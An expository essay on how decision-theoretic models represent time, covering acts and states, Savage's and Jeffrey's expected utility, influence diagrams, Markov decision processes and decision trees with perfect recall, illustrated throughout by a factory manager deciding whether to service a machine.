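# Time in decision problems: how models represent what comes before and after a choice

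## What "before" can mean in a decision problem

A decision problem arises when an agent can do one of several things and cares about the result. Decision theory studies which of them it is rational to choose, and game theory studies situations where several agents' choices affect one another. Both fields use small models, and each model represents time in some way, even if only implicitly. When the agent chooses, some events have already happened and others could still turn out differently. The agent knows about a few of these events and will learn of the rest too late. In ordinary speech, "before" and "after" cover all of these distinctions, which is harmless for most choices because the different meanings of "before" usually agree. When they disagree, a model that doesn't distinguish them can lead to the wrong act.

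### Acts, outcomes and states

A manager runs one machine in a factory. She can service it tonight, at a cost of 10. A failure tomorrow would cost her 100. The chance of a failure is 0.4 if she leaves the machine alone and 0.1 if she services it.

Servicing the machine and leaving it alone are the *acts* open to her. Bradley's chapter *Decision Problems* reserves the idea of an option for things an agent can do and can equally well refrain from doing, so keeping the machine running for certain is not an act here, however much she would like it to be. An *outcome* is what an act leads to, given how the rest of the world turns out. (Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* set the pattern for modern decision theory, wrote "consequences" instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out.) *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome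 is by the agent's own standards. For the manager it is enough to count money, with costs as negative numbers:

| | Machine runs tomorrow | Machine fails tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Service tonight | −10 | −110 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | −100 |

*Probability* measures how strongly the agent expects something, from 0 for what she rules out to 1 for what she is sure of. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities it may lead to, with each utility weighted by its probability. In symbols, with A for the act and S for each way things may turn out:

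EU(A) = sum over every S of P(S if A) × u(A, S)

If the manager services the machine, the weights are 0.9 on −10 and 0.1 on −110. If she leaves it alone, they are 0.6 on 0 and 0.4 on −100. Expected utility theory requires the agent to pick an act with the highest weighted sum. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes the theory as the traditional standard for choice under uncertainty.

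"Runs" and "fails" form a *partition*, a division of the possibilities into parts that do not overlap and leave nothing out. A partition is in effect a question and its possible answers. "Will the machine fail tomorrow?" has two answers. "At what hour, if at all, will it fail?" has more, so it divides the same possibilities more finely. Theorists also use partitions to represent knowledge. A warning light that is either on or off divides the machine's possible conditions into two parts, and a manager who looks at the light learns only which part contains the machine's actual condition.

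How finely to divide is partly a matter of judgement. Savage had in mind a "grand world" problem, whose states and outcomes leave out nothing the agent cares about, but no real agent could write one down. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's test for the smaller problems people solve in practice, which allows an agent to rely on one if she has good reason to believe that the full problem would give the same answer. The manager's table leaves out overtime pay and the hour of the breakdown, which is probably harmless. It also leaves out whether the choice can affect which state occurs, and that omission can lead to a seriously wrong answer.

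Comparing losses one column of the table at a time is misleading, because servicing the machine raises the chance that it will run. If the machine is going to fail, the manager loses 110 by servicing it and 100 by leaving it alone. If it is going to run, she loses 10 with the service and nothing without it. By this reasoning, she should never pay for a service. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who makes the same mistake about an exam. He reasons that he will either pass or not, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, but he ignores that studying raises his chance of passing.

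An argument by columns works only if the columns are *states of nature*, ways the world might be that the agent's choice does not affect. According to *Decision Problems*, Savage required states to be independent of the act both causally and in probability, and required each state to determine what every act would lead to. The wear already on a bearing tonight qualifies, and so does the size of tomorrow's orders, provided that servicing the machine does not affect what customers buy. A state of nature can therefore lie in the future. Tomorrow's failure does not qualify, because servicing the machine can affect it. The term *system state* covers the machine's condition at noon tomorrow. It means the condition of the world at one time step, which earlier choices may have changed.

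### Four orders

*Physical order* is the order in which events happen by the clock. The manager decides at nine in the evening, and the machine fails or keeps running the next day.

The *order of information* concerns which events the agent can know about when she chooses. Suppose an engineer tested the bearing in the afternoon and left the result in a sealed envelope. By nine o'clock the result exists, but the manager can't use it. Rapoport (1997), in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, recounts that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, had separate words for the two relations. A move has "anteriority" over another if it happens earlier, and "preliminarity" if the player making the other move already knows its result. Preliminarity implies anteriority, but the envelope example shows that the converse is false.

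The two relations also differ in whether they are transitive. If one event is earlier than a second and the second is earlier than a third, the first is earlier than the third. Information does not always carry over this way. The engineer may give the manager the test result, and the manager may give the repair crew an order without the crew ever learning the result.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern drew this distinction, then dropped clock order from their theory as irrelevant and defined the tree form of a game by information alone. A player who cannot observe an earlier move cannot make her own move depend on it, so for her the game is the same as one in which everybody moves at once. Experiments suggest that people do not quite play that way. In one that Rapoport describes, 45 students at the University of Haifa, in groups of five, each requested units from a common pool. If a group's requests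 came to more than the pool held, all five got nothing. Each student knew their place in the order but nothing about the earlier requests. Students in first place asked for 139 units on average, and students in last place asked for 102. When the students knew the exact size of the pool, however, the effect of position was not statistically significant.

One reply is that knowing the order of play was useful to those students. Many games have several equilibria (combinations of moves where no player gains by changing only her own move), and a commonly known order of play can help the players settle on one. Capra, Holt and Lin (2025), in *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, therefore tested two games that each have only one equilibrium. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim an amount between 4 and 8. Both receive the lower claim, with a bonus for the player who made it and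 a penalty for the other. First movers, whose claims stayed hidden, claimed 5.57 on average and second movers 6.14; 37 per cent of first movers chose the equilibrium claim, against 15 per cent of second movers. In the other game, a trust game between an investor and a trustee, order made no significant difference.

Nobody has a simple explanation for this pattern. If first movers had simply imagined that the other player could see them, they should have claimed the maximum, but their claims moved in the opposite direction. *Uncertainty Revisited*, a *Michigan Law Review* article on how people treat guesses about the past, reports a related finding that involves only luck. At the same odds, people bet more willingly on a future die toss than on a past toss whose result they have not seen.

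The *order of dependence* concerns which events affect which others. It usually matches the order in time, since causes usually precede their effects. Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, treat that regularity as a puzzle. One answer, which goes back to David Hume, is that "cause" is just our name for the earlier of two connected events. Price (2005), in *Causal Perspectivalism*, argues that the concept of a cause depends on the viewpoint of an agent who deliberates, and that this explains its direction in time better than rival accounts do. A manager can choose sensibly without settling this debate, but she needs to distinguish dependence from mere sequence, because many earlier events make no difference to later ones. For example, the night watchman walks past the machine before it fails, but his walk doesn't affect the failure.

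Dependence also differs from evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin of unknown bias that lands heads, which is a reason to expect heads on the next toss but does not cause it. Dependence and evidence can also run in opposite directions. A worn bearing heats a machine's casing, so the heat depends on the wear, but the manager feels the heat first and infers the wear from it. The essay *time is homogeneous sequentially composable determination*, which collects orders that resemble time, gives the example of archaeologists, who uncover the most recent remains first and so learn about the past in reverse order.

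The *order of deliberation*, or logical time, is the order in which things come in the reasoning that settles an act, which may differ from their order in clock time. The standard illustration is from Demski's *Logical Time* (2018). A chess player considers moving her bishop, follows the imagined game to a defeat several moves later, and leaves the bishop where it is. The defeat never happens in clock time, but it comes before the real move in her reasoning because that move depends on what she found in the imagined game. Demski offers the idea as an aid to intuition and warns readers against taking it too seriously. It is the least well defined of the four orders.

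The manager reasons in the same way when she pictures tomorrow's breakdown and then sends for the crew. The breakdown depends on whether she services the machine, but she thinks of the breakdown before deciding. She can also work out her response to a fact before learning it. For example, at lunch she may resolve to service the machine if the warning light is on, but not look at the light until nine.

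The order of reasoning and the order of clock time differ most sharply when someone forecasts an act. Suppose a supplier who knows the manager's habits concludes this morning that she will skip the service, and ships her a spare part. The forecast precedes her decision by the clock, but it follows a rough version of that decision in the order of reasoning, since the supplier had to work out what she would do. Demski describes prediction as an attempt to place oneself later in logical time than the event being predicted. Philosophers have argued most about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor fills a box according to a forecast of the agent's choice. In *Saving Time* (2021), Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, suggests that an abstract model of the act comes before the filling of the box, although the act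 itself comes later. He adds that allowing several kinds of "before" does not clear up everything, because the different orders are entangled and seem in some cases to form loops.

### What a model has to settle

A model of the manager's choice must represent what is fixed at nine o'clock, what she can still change and what she knows. In his commentary *The Practical Arrow*, Price agrees with Jenann Ismael and Roger Penrose that what sets the past apart is that we cannot affect it, however little we know of it. They reject the view that the past is whatever we know and the future whatever we do not. The result in the envelope is fixed, though the manager does not know it. If the power company has announced a cut for tomorrow afternoon, she knows about it but cannot prevent it. A failure tomorrow is uncertain, but she can make it less likely.

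According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two theories of choice from the early 1980s build the distinction between what is fixed and what can change into the states. Brian Skyrms separated the factors an act may influence from those it may not, and averaged over the second group last. David Lewis used states he called dependency hypotheses, each a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. For example, part of one hypothesis might be that the machine will fail if the manager leaves it alone and run if she services it. Her choice determines which of these conditions is met, but not whether the hypothesis is true.

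The answers change as the evening goes on. Garrabrant compares the passage of time to a ritual in which "opportunities are destroyed and knowledge is created", and the two processes need not happen at the same rate. If the crew goes home at ten and the engineer opens the envelope at eleven, the manager who waits for the result will learn it too late to act on it. A table with two rows and two columns cannot represent this unless someone adds waiting as another act and works out in advance what it would lead to.

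How much of this can a table represent, and what do diagrams and time steps add when a choice changes what happens later? Decision trees put choices and chance events in sequence and use information sets to mark which points the agent cannot tell apart. Is a plan that looks best at the start of such a tree still the right one to follow halfway through, and what if the agent has forgotten how she got there? Does the modeller have to specify the order of moves, or can it be derived from who knows what, or from which variables are independent of which? When someone has accurately predicted an act, which of the four orders should guide the agent about to perform it? What may she treat as settled when she chooses?

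## Choices that change what happens later

In each column of the manager's table, leaving the machine alone costs 10 less than servicing it. Weighting the columns by probability does not change this if she gives "fails" the same probability, p, for both acts. Her expected cost is then 100p if she leaves the machine alone and 10 + 100p if she services it, so no value of p makes the service worth buying. But the actual chance of failure is 0.4 without the service and 0.1 with it, which makes the expected costs 40 without the service and 20 with it.

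Her argument relies on *dominance*, the principle that an agent should prefer one act to another if it has the better outcome in every state, but her columns are not states of nature. Titelbaum, in a draft textbook chapter called *Decision Theory*, illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A nation must decide whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and it expects its rival to copy whatever it does. War has a utility of −100 if both are armed and −50 if neither is, while peace has a utility of 0 with the weapons and 50 without them. Disarming is therefore better by 50 in both war and peace. But a believer in deterrence may put the chance of war at 0.1 if the nation arms and 0.8 if it disarms, which gives arming an expected utility of −10 and disarming −30. Someone with the same utilities who thinks the weapons make no difference to the chance of war should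 still disarm.

### Changing the columns or changing the weights

Savage's remedy is to choose columns that the act cannot affect. Whether the machine fails tomorrow depends partly on the manager, but how it would respond to each of her acts does not. She can therefore use the possible responses as her states:

| | Fails either way (0.1) | Fails only if unserviced (0.3) | Never fails (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
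| Service tonight | −110 | −10 | −10 |
| Leave it alone | −100 | −100 | 0 |

Each column has a single probability, which stays the same whatever she does. The expected utility of an act is

EU(A) = sum over every S of P(S) × u(A, S)

This is 0.1 × −110 + 0.3 × −10 + 0.6 × −10 = −20 for the service, and 0.1 × −100 + 0.3 × −100 + 0.6 × 0 = −40 for leaving the machine alone. Dominance no longer applies, since the service is worse by 10 if the machine fails either way or never fails, but better by 90 if the machine fails only when unserviced.

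*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) gives a general method for finding such states. The method lists the acts and the possible outcomes, and defines each state by the outcome it assigns to every act. With *a* acts and *c* outcomes, there are at most *c* to the power of *a* states. The manager has two acts, and the machine either runs or fails, so there are four states. Her table omits "fails only if serviced", to which she gives zero probability. A manager whose crew might damage the machine while servicing it might give that state some probability.

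The recipe also gives a precise test of whether a choice affects an event. Heckerman and Shachter call an event unresponsive to a decision if, in every state the agent thinks possible, it turns out the same way for every act. Tomorrow's failure is responsive because the manager thinks the machine may be one that fails only if it isn't serviced. If she became certain that servicing made no difference, the failure would be a state of nature for her.

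The manager will never observe some of these states. If she services the machine and it runs, she cannot tell whether it would have failed without the service. Heckerman and Shachter trace the idea to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who in 1923 compared the yields of different crops on plots that each carried only one crop. From maintenance records, the manager can learn that 40 per cent of unserviced machines fail and 10 per cent of serviced ones do, but not that the probabilities of the three responses are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The records would fit equally well if 4 per cent of machines failed either way, 36 per cent failed only if unserviced, 6 per cent failed only if serviced and 54 per cent never failed. The expected costs are 20 and 40 on either assumption, so this decision does not depend on which is right. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*,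 develops an approach to causation without such "potential responses", and considers it more straightforward for that reason.

Jeffrey's remedy keeps the original columns and changes the weights:

EU(A) = sum over every S of P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Here P(S | A), the probability of S conditional on A, is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. With weights of 0.1 and 0.4 on "fails", the totals are again −20 and −40. The two methods agree because an unserviced machine fails if it is of the kind that fails either way (0.1) or of the kind that fails only if unserviced (0.3), and these add up to 0.4. Adding them this way assumes that the manager's choice gives no evidence about which kind of machine she has. If she usually calls the crew after hearing the bearing grind, calling them is useful but is also evidence that the machine is in bad condition, and evidential and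 causal decision theory then evaluate the call differently.

Jeffrey's formula also gives the same answer however finely the agent divides the possibilities. It returns −20 and −40 whether the columns are "runs" and "fails" or the three responses, whereas Savage's formula gives the right answer only with the response columns. Thoma reports that James Joyce considers this a major advantage for agents who have to simplify their problems. Skyrms writes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) that Jeffrey wanted to handle states that depend on acts without using causal concepts.

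Savage also hoped to infer an agent's probabilities and utilities from her preferences among acts. His proof counts every way of assigning outcomes to states as an act, and it requires the agent to have a preference between every pair of them. Some of these acts are absurd, such as Thoma's example of one that would make the agent very happy even if the apocalypse came tomorrow. The manager would have to rank an act that keeps the machine running in the state where it fails whatever she does. Later work has weakened this requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes, Gaifman and Liu obtained essentially Savage's result in 2018 with only two constant acts, meaning acts that have the same outcome in every state.

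One of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, leads to a circularity that is harder to remove. The axiom requires an agent who compares two acts to ignore any state in which both have the same outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main entry on decision theory points out that this is reasonable only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. A theorist must therefore know which states the agent considers independent of her acts before he can use her preferences to find out what she believes. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, object that many real problems do not come with a set of states. People think in instructions such as "if the light is on, call the crew", and an analyst translates these into a table. They start from preferences among such instructions and prove that, if the preferences meet certain conditions, at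 least one set of states and outcomes represents them, and usually more than one does.

The main objection to Jeffrey's theory is that P(S | A) seems to require a probability for A, so an agent must assign probabilities to her own options while deciding among them. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi rejected such probabilities, while Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz have defended them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry adds that Jeffrey's agent looks at her own options as an outsider would. It also reports that in his theory an agent's preferences do not uniquely determine her beliefs, because two probability functions can fit the same preferences and still disagree about which of two events is more likely.

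These are mostly problems for anyone who wants to derive beliefs from preferences. The manager can take 0.1 and 0.4 from the maintenance records without deciding how likely she is to call the crew. She needs less to apply Jeffrey's formula, which uses only those two numbers. To use Savage's states, she must make a judgement that no record can fully support, but the states specify what is already fixed when she chooses.

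### Arrows for knowledge and arrows for influence

Both remedies become unwieldy once there are several choices. Suppose the manager decides every night for a week whether to service the machine, and each day it either runs or stops. There are 128 possible sequences of acts and 128 possible sequences of results, so there are up to 128 to the power of 128 response states. Most of these are impossible, such as any state in which Tuesday's breakdown depends on Friday's service. The manager knows this from the order of events, which the form of a table doesn't represent.

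Influence diagrams represent how a choice changes what happens later. Ronald Howard and James Matheson invented them in the mid-1970s, and their *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2005) credits the diagrams with showing the sequence of decisions and the information behind them in one drawing. *From the Guest Editor* (Horvitz, 2005) explains that their original account circulated only as a 1981 technical report, which readers had trouble finding until a journal printed it in 2005.

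An influence diagram has a circle for each chance variable, a square for each decision and a diamond for each source of utility, with arrows between them. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000) explain in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* that an arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when she makes it, while an arrow into a chance variable or a utility marks dependence on the node the arrow comes from. No path of arrows may lead back to its starting point.

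To draw the manager's problem, suppose that the bearing is worn with probability 0.4. A worn bearing always fails unless it is serviced, in which case it fails with probability 0.25. A sound bearing never fails. The chances of failure are then the same as before, 0.4 without servicing and 0.1 with it. The engineer's test correctly shows whether the bearing is worn.

| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Wear → test result | The result depends on the wear |
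| Test result → service | The manager knows the result when she decides |
| Wear → failure | Failure depends on the wear |
| Service → failure | Failure depends on whether she services the machine |
| Service → cost, failure → cost | The total cost depends on both |

If the result stays in its sealed envelope, the arrow from "test result" to "service" disappears and nothing else changes. The manager can then either service the machine or not, and the better option costs 20 on average. With the arrow, she can pick an act for each result, which gives her four rules to choose from. The best rule is to service the machine only if the bearing is worn. She then pays for a service 40 per cent of the time and suffers a failure 10 per cent of the time. Her expected cost is 4 + 10 = 14, so opening the envelope is worth 20 − 14 = 6 to her.

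The diagram distinguishes the order of dependence from the order of information. A path of arrows leads from "wear" to "service", but no arrow connects them directly, so the diagram does not imply that the manager has seen the bearing.

The ban on loops rules out some questions that sound sensible, such as what it would be worth to the manager to know, before choosing, whether the machine will fail tomorrow. An arrow from "failure" to "service" would complete a loop, since service affects failure, and the question has no clear answer because what she learned would depend on what she then did. Heckerman and Shachter recommend redrawing such diagrams in *canonical form*, where every uncertain event that a decision affects becomes a fixed function of the decision and of variables that the decision does not affect. For the machine, the unaffected variable is its response: it fails either way,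 fails only if unserviced, or never fails. These responses are Savage's states, now drawn as a circle in the diagram. The manager can sensibly ask what knowing the response would be worth. If she knew it, she would buy a service only when it would prevent a failure, so her expected cost would be 0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 13. That is 7 less than without the information, so no information about the machine can be worth more than 7 to her.

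In an ordinary influence diagram, the arrows between chance variables need not show what causes what. A hot casing and a worn bearing tend to occur together, and an arrow from heat to wear can represent the same probabilities as an arrow from wear to heat. The direction matters if the manager considers cooling the casing with a fan, which would do nothing for the bearing. In the 1990s, Heckerman's *A Decision-Based View of Causality* introduced *causal influence diagrams* to correct faults of this kind. In current usage, for example in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), a causal influence diagram is a causal network whose variables are divided into chance, decision and utility variables. Because the network's arrows represent causes, it can also be used to predict what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside. Arrows into a decision still show the information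 the agent has when she decides, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also states.

Causal diagrams have become popular in philosophy too, sometimes without their formal definitions. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) argues that decision theorists often treat them as aids to thought rather than as mathematical objects, which makes their conclusions hard to judge. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) proposes giving a variable its own utility node (a diamond) only if it contributes value locally, with arrows into the node from that variable and its direct effects. Wear would get no such node, since the manager cares about it only for what it leads to.

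### Remembering earlier decisions

When an influence diagram contains several decisions, the traditional rules put them in a single order in time. They also assume *no forgetting*, which means that at each decision the agent still knows everything she knew at earlier decisions, as well as what she chose. (Game theorists call the corresponding property of decision trees perfect recall.) The arrows implied by this assumption can be left out of the diagram, but the agent may have a lot to remember. Nilsson and Lauritzen describe a pig breeder who raises pigs for four months. In each of the first three, a vet uses an unreliable test to check every pig for a disease, then decides whether to treat it. At the end, a healthy pig sells for more than a sick one. With two possible results and two possible acts each month, someone who remembers everything about a pig could be in any of 32 situations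 at the third treatment decision, one for each combination of three results and two earlier acts.

This breeder, however, keeps no records of individual pigs and decides on the latest result alone, so he has to plan for two situations instead of 32. In a *limited-memory influence diagram*, which represents this, the agent has only the information that arrows bring into the current decision. If no arrow leads from the first month's test to the third month's decision, the agent no longer has that result. Limited memory also suits teams whose members decide separately, as *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012) notes, because one member may never have had the information that another used. For example, a maintenance crew on the day shift may not know what the night shift saw. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2013) adds that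 a modeller can remove arrows even when the agent could remember the information, to keep the problem small enough to solve.

Forgetting makes the decisions harder to separate. If a pig tests positive in the third month, the chance that it is really ill depends on how the vet treated pigs in the first two months. Without a full record, the breeder can't look up this pig's treatment and has to reason from the rule he followed, so the best rule for the third month depends on the rules for the earlier months. The best rule for the first month also depends on what he will do later, so he has no obvious place to start.

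An agent who forgets nothing can work backward from the final decision. For each possible record, she finds the best final act, which is the same whatever rule produced the record. She then treats the final decision as a chance event with known probabilities, moves to the decision before it, and repeats the procedure. Nilsson and Lauritzen call a limited-memory diagram *soluble* if this procedure still works. It works if, at each step, the information at hand and the act chosen make all the other decisions irrelevant to the utilities that the act can still affect. In the simpler wording of *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022), the agent can always choose the best rule without knowing which rules governed past decisions. Full memory guarantees this but is often unnecessary. In one of Nilsson and Lauritzen's examples, which has four decisions,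 the agent can safely ignore two of the earlier ones when making the last.

### One model for every time step

The extreme case is a problem in which the present condition of the world makes the whole of the past irrelevant. A *Markov decision process* describes such a problem by using the same small model at every time step. It consists of

- a set of system states, such as "running" and "failed";
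- a set of acts;
- a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next system state is s′ if the present one is s and the agent does a;
- a reward r(s, a), the utility she receives during the step.

The transition probability depends only on the present system state and act, which is called the Markov property. If the machine is running today, how it came to be running does not affect the probability that it will run tomorrow for a given act.

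To choose well, the agent must count what an act brings in now and also the position it leaves her in. Let V_t(s) be the highest expected total she can obtain from step t onward if the system state is s. The *Bellman equation*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines this value by way of the next one:

V_t(s) = maximum over a of [ r(s, a) + sum over every s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V_{t+1}(s′) ]

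V is zero after the last step, so the agent solves the equation for the last step first and works backward, as she would in an influence diagram.

Suppose the machine earns 100 in each period it runs. Once it fails, it earns nothing and no one can repair it. A service costs 10. The machine is running now, and two periods remain. Servicing it in one period raises the chance that it is still running in the next from 0.6 to 0.9.

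| | Earned this period | Expected later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last period, service | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Last period, leave alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| First period, service | 90 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 180 |
| First period, leave alone | 100 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 160 |

The service is worth buying in the first period but not in the last, when no later income depends on the machine. The machine's condition and the effect of the service are the same both times, so the difference comes entirely from the time remaining. A service costs 10 and adds 0.3 to the chance of having a running machine next period, so it is worth buying whenever a running machine will then be worth more than 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33.

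If there is no last period, models usually multiply each later reward by a discount factor below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a running machine that the manager services every night is worth V = 90 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 474. Skipping tonight's service would give 100 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 474, or about 356. She should service the machine every night, and her best choice no longer depends on the date.

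The example also shows that the same fact can be open at one decision and fixed at another. On the first night, the service affects whether the machine will be running in the second period, so this is not a state of nature. Once the second period begins, the manager can no longer change whether the machine is running at its start. A modeller therefore has to specify which decision each state applies to.

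Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023), in *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, use one set of states as both states of nature and system states. For Savage, an act is a function from states to outcomes, so an agent cannot follow one act with another, because the first ends in an outcome and the second must start from a state. Bjorndahl and Halpern make acts functions from states to states, so doing α and then β means applying β's function to the result of α's. A plan can then include conditions that the agent checks along the way, as in walking to a café and, if it is open, calling a friend. The starting state determines whether a condition at the start of a plan holds, but to work out whether a later one will hold, the agent also needs to know what her earlier steps will bring about. Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that if an agent's preferences among such plans satisfy suitable axioms, she acts as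 if she were maximising expected utility.

### Seeing only part of the system

So far the manager has seen at each step whether the machine is running, and nothing else about it has mattered. If what matters is wear inside the bearing, she has to decide without seeing the system state. A *partially observable* Markov decision process adds observations, such as a warning light, and the probability of each observation in each system state. The agent now needs a probability for every system state, and she updates these probabilities after each act and observation. If she does a and then observes o, her new probability for s′ is proportional to

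P(o | s′) × sum over every s of P(s′ | s, a) × P(s)

The sum gives the probability that the system has moved to each state, and the factor in front of it adjusts this for what she has just seen. Her set of probabilities then replaces the system state in the Bellman equation.

On one night, the same bearing as before is worn with probability 0.4. The warning light is on 90 per cent of the time when the bearing is worn and 20 per cent of the time when it is sound. If the light is on, the probability of wear rises to 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75. If it is off, the probability falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.08. If b is the probability of wear, leaving the machine alone costs 100b on average and servicing it costs 10 + 25b, so she should call the crew when b is above about 0.13. She should therefore service the machine only when the light is on, at an expected cost of 17.8. The light saves her 2.2 on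 average, compared with 6 for the engineer's reliable test.

The manager does not need to keep a log of every reading over several nights, because her current probabilities already contain everything in the log that is relevant to the future. If she forgets them, she is in the same position as the pig breeder. She also has a new reason to act, since some actions are worth taking for what she learns from them. Opening the casing does not improve the bearing, but it may let her avoid an unnecessary service. She can learn even by leaving the machine alone. A worn bearing always fails without a service, so if the machine is still running the next day, the bearing was sound.

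### When the world does not wait

A Markov decision process usually assumes that the agent observes, chooses and acts in a single instant, and that the world changes only afterwards. Influence diagrams and decision trees show the order of decisions and observations but not how long anything takes, as Broe and Jeppesen (2003) observe in their Aalborg University master's thesis, *Influence Diagrams Involving Time, a Framework for Decision Problems Involving Time*. In their example of a Friday night in town, going to the stadium to see a football match that starts at eight is not an option at ten. Payoffs may also arrive after the decision, as when someone sells shares and receives the money the next day. Broe and Jeppesen extend influence diagrams with variables for time, which can affect the available options as well as probabilities and utilities.

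The timing of the result matters to the manager because the crew goes home at ten. If the engineer can open the envelope at half past nine, the manager should wait for the result, which lowers her expected cost from 20 to 14. If he cannot open it until eleven, waiting means having no service, at an expected cost of 40. If she could call the crew back after ten for an extra charge of x, she would need them 40 per cent of the time, so waiting would cost 14 + 0.4x on average and be worthwhile only if x were below 15. In all of these cases she learns the same result before she makes her final choice. A diagram of this order alone would not show whether waiting is worthwhile, so the modeller has to include the closing time in the options themselves.

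An act can also take effect late. Return to the machine that earns 100 a period, and suppose that a service ordered and paid for in one period does nothing until the next. It then protects the machine one step later than before. With two periods left, ordering in the first gives 90 + 0.6 × 100 = 150, against 160 for leaving the machine alone, so the service that was right without the delay is now wrong. With three periods left, ordering at once is right again, but only just:

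- order now: 90 + 0.6 × (100 + 0.9 × 100) = 204
- never order: 100 + 0.6 × (100 + 0.6 × 100) = 196

Without the delay, the best plan would be worth 252. Part of the loss comes from machines that fail after the manager has paid but while the order is still pending.

The delay also breaks the Markov property if the only system states are "running" and "failed". Suppose two managers each have a running machine with two periods to go. One ordered a service last night and can expect 190, while the other did not and can expect 160. Both machines are in the same condition, so condition alone does not determine what will happen. The standard fix is to include the pending order in the system state, which then has the values "running, service on order", "running, nothing on order" and "failed". The Bellman equation applies again because the present state now records the earlier order. If an order took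 five nights to arrive, the system state would have to include the orders from all five.

Deliberation also takes time. With three periods left and no delay in the service, a manager who services the machine tonight can expect 252. If she spends tonight thinking and services it tomorrow, she can expect 100 + 0.6 × 180 = 208, the same as if she had decided to leave the machine alone tonight. While she thinks, she is in effect choosing the default, so a realistic model must list "keep thinking" among the acts and give it the default's transition probabilities. Her information also goes out of date, because the machine may fail while she thinks. She should therefore choose an act that suits the machine's likely condition when the act takes effect. A night's thought lowers her expected return by 44, so it is worthwhile only if it improves her later choices by more than that. Working out whether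 it will also takes time, so she needs a rule for when to stop thinking and act.

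## Decision trees, information and plans made in advance

A *decision tree*, which game theorists call the *extensive form*, shows every way the evening could go for a manager who can call the crew at once, wait for a test result or think for another hour. It starts at a single point, the root, and branches at *choice points*, where the branches are acts, and at *chance points*, where they are events, each with a probability. Every path finishes at an end point with a utility. An influence diagram has one square for the decision about the service, whereas a tree has a separate choice point for every situation in which the manager might make that decision.

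*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) defines a decision tree as a set of sequences of moves. If the set contains a sequence, it also contains every shorter sequence that begins it, down to the empty sequence, which is the root. Each sequence is the past path to one point of the tree. The points divide into end points, chance points and choice points, and the choice points are grouped into *information sets*. The agent knows which information set she is in, but not which point in it. The same acts must be available at every point of an information set, because otherwise she could work out from the available acts where she was.

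A *plan*, or strategy, gives one act for each information set, including those the plan itself keeps the decision maker from reaching. If the manager plans to scrap the machine tonight, her plan still includes an act for tomorrow in case she keeps it.

### Working backward from the end

Suppose a chance event before the manager's choice determines the machine's disposition, meaning how it would respond to each act. If a test reveals the disposition before she decides, each of her three choice points is a separate information set.

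| Disposition | Probability | Cost with service | Cost without | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails either way | 0.1 | 110 | 100 | Leave alone |
| Fails only if unserviced | 0.3 | 10 | 100 | Service |
| Never fails | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | Leave alone |

*Backward induction* solves a tree from its ends. The agent finds the best act at each of the last choice points, replaces each point with the value of its best act, and moves one step back. Here the three choice points become costs of 100, 10 and 0. Their probability-weighted average at the root is 13, the same expected cost as in the influence diagram.

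Without the test, the three choice points form one information set, and the manager must do the same thing at all of them. She averages the costs across the three points before choosing, which gives 20 for servicing the machine and 40 for leaving it alone. The engineer's bearing test gives her partial information. A worn bearing may belong to a machine that fails either way or to one that fails only if unserviced, so these two points share an information set, and "never fails" has its own. Her expected cost is then 14, as before. The tree has the same points and costs in all three cases, but the expected cost falls from 20 to 14 to 13 as the partition into information sets gets finer.

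A finer partition cannot raise the lowest expected cost if the information is free and does not alter the machine. With the full test, the manager has eight plans, one for each way of assigning two acts to three information sets. Two of them use the same act whatever the result, and these are the only plans she has without the test. She can therefore always do as well as before by ignoring the result. This argument assumes that she will carry out whichever plan is best, which does not hold in some theories of choice.

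### Perfect recall

When an information set contains several points, the agent needs to know how likely she is to be at each. These probabilities can depend on what she did earlier, which she may have forgotten. In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn identified which trees have this problem.

Piccione and Rubinstein state his condition in terms of the agent's *experience* at a choice point, the sequence of information sets she has passed through and acts she has taken to get there. A tree has *perfect recall* if the agent's experience is the same at any two points in the same information set. The chance of reaching a point is the product of the probabilities along the path to it, some for chance events and some for the agent's own acts. With perfect recall, she takes the same acts on the way to every point in an information set, so the probabilities of those acts cancel out when she compares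 the points. She can then work out her beliefs at the last information sets without first settling her earlier choices, and backward induction works as before.

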